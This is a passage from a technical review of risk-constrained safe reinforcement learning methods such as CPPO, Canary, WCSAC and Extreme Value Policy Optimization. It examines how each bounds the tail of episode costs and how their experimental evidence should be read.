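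The CPPO in this test also differs considerably from the original 2022 algorithm, which placed a moving floor on the CVaR of returns to make policies robust to disturbances. The fixed limit on a separate cost used here is a fairer test of safety, but the result is stronger evidence against this adaptation than against the original.

EcoAnt's design may also suit Canary. In the January version, an episode ended as soon as the battery ran dry. If the later test kept this rule and its limit of 150 was the battery's capacity, no episode could exceed the limit by more than the energy of one step, which is about 4 units with all eight joints at full torque. CVaR would then be at most about 154 whether 3% or 69% of episodes drained the battery. A multiplier driven by the size of the CVaR violation would get nearly the same weak signal in both cases. This might explain why CPPO needed a gain ten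 times as high on EcoAnt as on PointGoal. The mean cost would still distinguish the two cases.

The strict 2% tail fraction also matters, because it leaves very few episodes for methods that learn from the tail. At 20%, they would have ten times as many, while Canary would still require two standard deviations for every distribution. The January result, where CPPO roughly met a 5% limit on IcyLake, hints that the ranking depends on the tail fraction, although the cost limit also changed between versions. Running the five methods at several tail fractions would show whether it does.

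On PointGoal, Canary was no safer than CVaR-CPO by one measure, the share of runs that met the safety requirement, which was 87% (26 of 30) for both. With so few runs, the true share for each could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Someone who trains a single policy with either method has perhaps a one in seven chance of getting an unsafe one. For CPPO, the chance was above one half on every task.

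### How far a normal distribution can be wrong

The Gaussian formula gives a factor smaller than 7, which would sacrifice less reward. Tangri and Calliess found that relying on this formula is dangerous because assuming a normal distribution understated the risk by up to six orders of magnitude.

Errors of this size are easy to produce. Suppose the limit is 5.9 standard deviations above the mean cost, and 0.2% of episodes exceed it. Under a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, only about two episodes in a billion would exceed the limit, a million times too few. Cantelli's inequality guarantees only a rate below 2.8%. The policy would fail Canary's condition but still be well within the requirement, as most of the real runs were.

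This is a serious problem for TRC and WCSAC at small tail fractions, but it matters less closer to the middle of the distribution. Tetteh and Fleming trained WCSAC with a Gaussian cost critic at α = 0.1 on the half-cheetah and the ant. They measured the tail directly over 100 test episodes per policy, and the worst tenth stayed within a budget of 25 in all three training runs. But they also fixed the multiplier at 5, so the penalty stayed in place however low the estimated risk was. The constant penalty may have kept the policies safe, rather than the accuracy of the Gaussian estimate.

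### Fitting the tail: Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Another option is to fit the tail's thickness to the data, as a middle ground between a normal tail, which can be far too thin, and Cantelli's worst case, which is usually too pessimistic. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with a result from extreme value theory. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale $s$ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

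Their method, EVO, places the threshold at the mean episode cost $m$ and fits the two parameters to the episodes above it. If a share $k$ of episodes lies above the mean, the cost that only a share $p$ of all episodes exceeds is

$$m+\frac{s}{\xi}\Big[\Big(\frac{p}{k}\Big)^{-\xi}-1\Big]$$

EVO requires this number to be at most $d$ and enforces it with CPO's trust-region step. Because the constraint bounds a quantile, it limits VaR rather than CVaR.

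Suppose the mean is 15, the scale is 5 and 40% of episodes lie above the mean. For $p=0.02$, the formula gives 30 if ξ is close to 0, 35.5 if ξ = 0.2 and 49.7 if ξ = 0.5. With 20 episodes, both $s$ and ξ must be estimated from the eight above the mean, so a single extreme episode can shift the result a lot.

To get more data, Gao and colleagues reuse episodes from earlier policies. They multiply each old cost by the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. This can correct the average cost, but it distorts the tail of the distribution. If an old episode cost 30 and its actions are now half as likely, the fit should give that episode half the weight. EVO instead treats its cost as 15, which may not exceed the threshold. The method also replays samples with extreme rewards or costs more often, and removing this feature reduced performance.

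The mean is also a doubtful choice of threshold, because it is not far out in the tail. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) warns that a threshold set too low can heavily bias the fit, since the Pareto approximation holds only far out in the tail. Gao and colleagues concede that the fit can be poor when extreme costs differ little from ordinary ones, though in their tests on training data from several tasks, the Pareto distribution matched the tail better than a normal distribution did.

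A user can't fix $p$ in advance because EVO adjusts it, making the tail constraint stricter while the mean cost is above $d$ and relaxing it while the mean cost is below. If the mean stays below the limit long enough, $p$ rises to $k$ and the bracket in the formula becomes 0, leaving $m\le d$, the same limit on expected cost as in CPO. EVO is therefore CPO with a safety margin that appears after violations and then fades. A theorem shows that a large enough margin rules out any violation of the expected-cost limit, but the margin must cover CPO's worst-case error, which can be far larger than the experiments' entire cost limit of 25.

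The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four speed-limit tasks, with six training runs each. In navigation, EVO's average cost quickly fell below 25 and stayed there, and its return was similar to CPO's. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier oscillated and often exceeded the limit. But the plots show average cost, so "zero violations" here means the mean stayed within the limit.

One summary score divides the average return during training by the share of individual episodes that violated the limit, plus a small constant. The five methods' scores are then scaled to add up to 1 on each task. EVO scored highest on seven of eight tasks. The exception was the swimmer, where Sauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, was marginally ahead. EVO's lead over the runner-up was 43% on the point robot's goal task and 26% on the car's, but at most about 2% on the speed-limit tasks.

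EVO adds little computation: fitting the tail took less than ten seconds in a 12-hour training run. It also worked with as few as 10 episodes per fit on one task and 20 on another. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works with little data. It could equally mean that the accuracy of the fit hardly matters once the mean cost is below the limit and the margin has shrunk. Measuring how often the final policies exceeded the limit of 25, as Tangri and Calliess did for their limits, would help distinguish these explanations.
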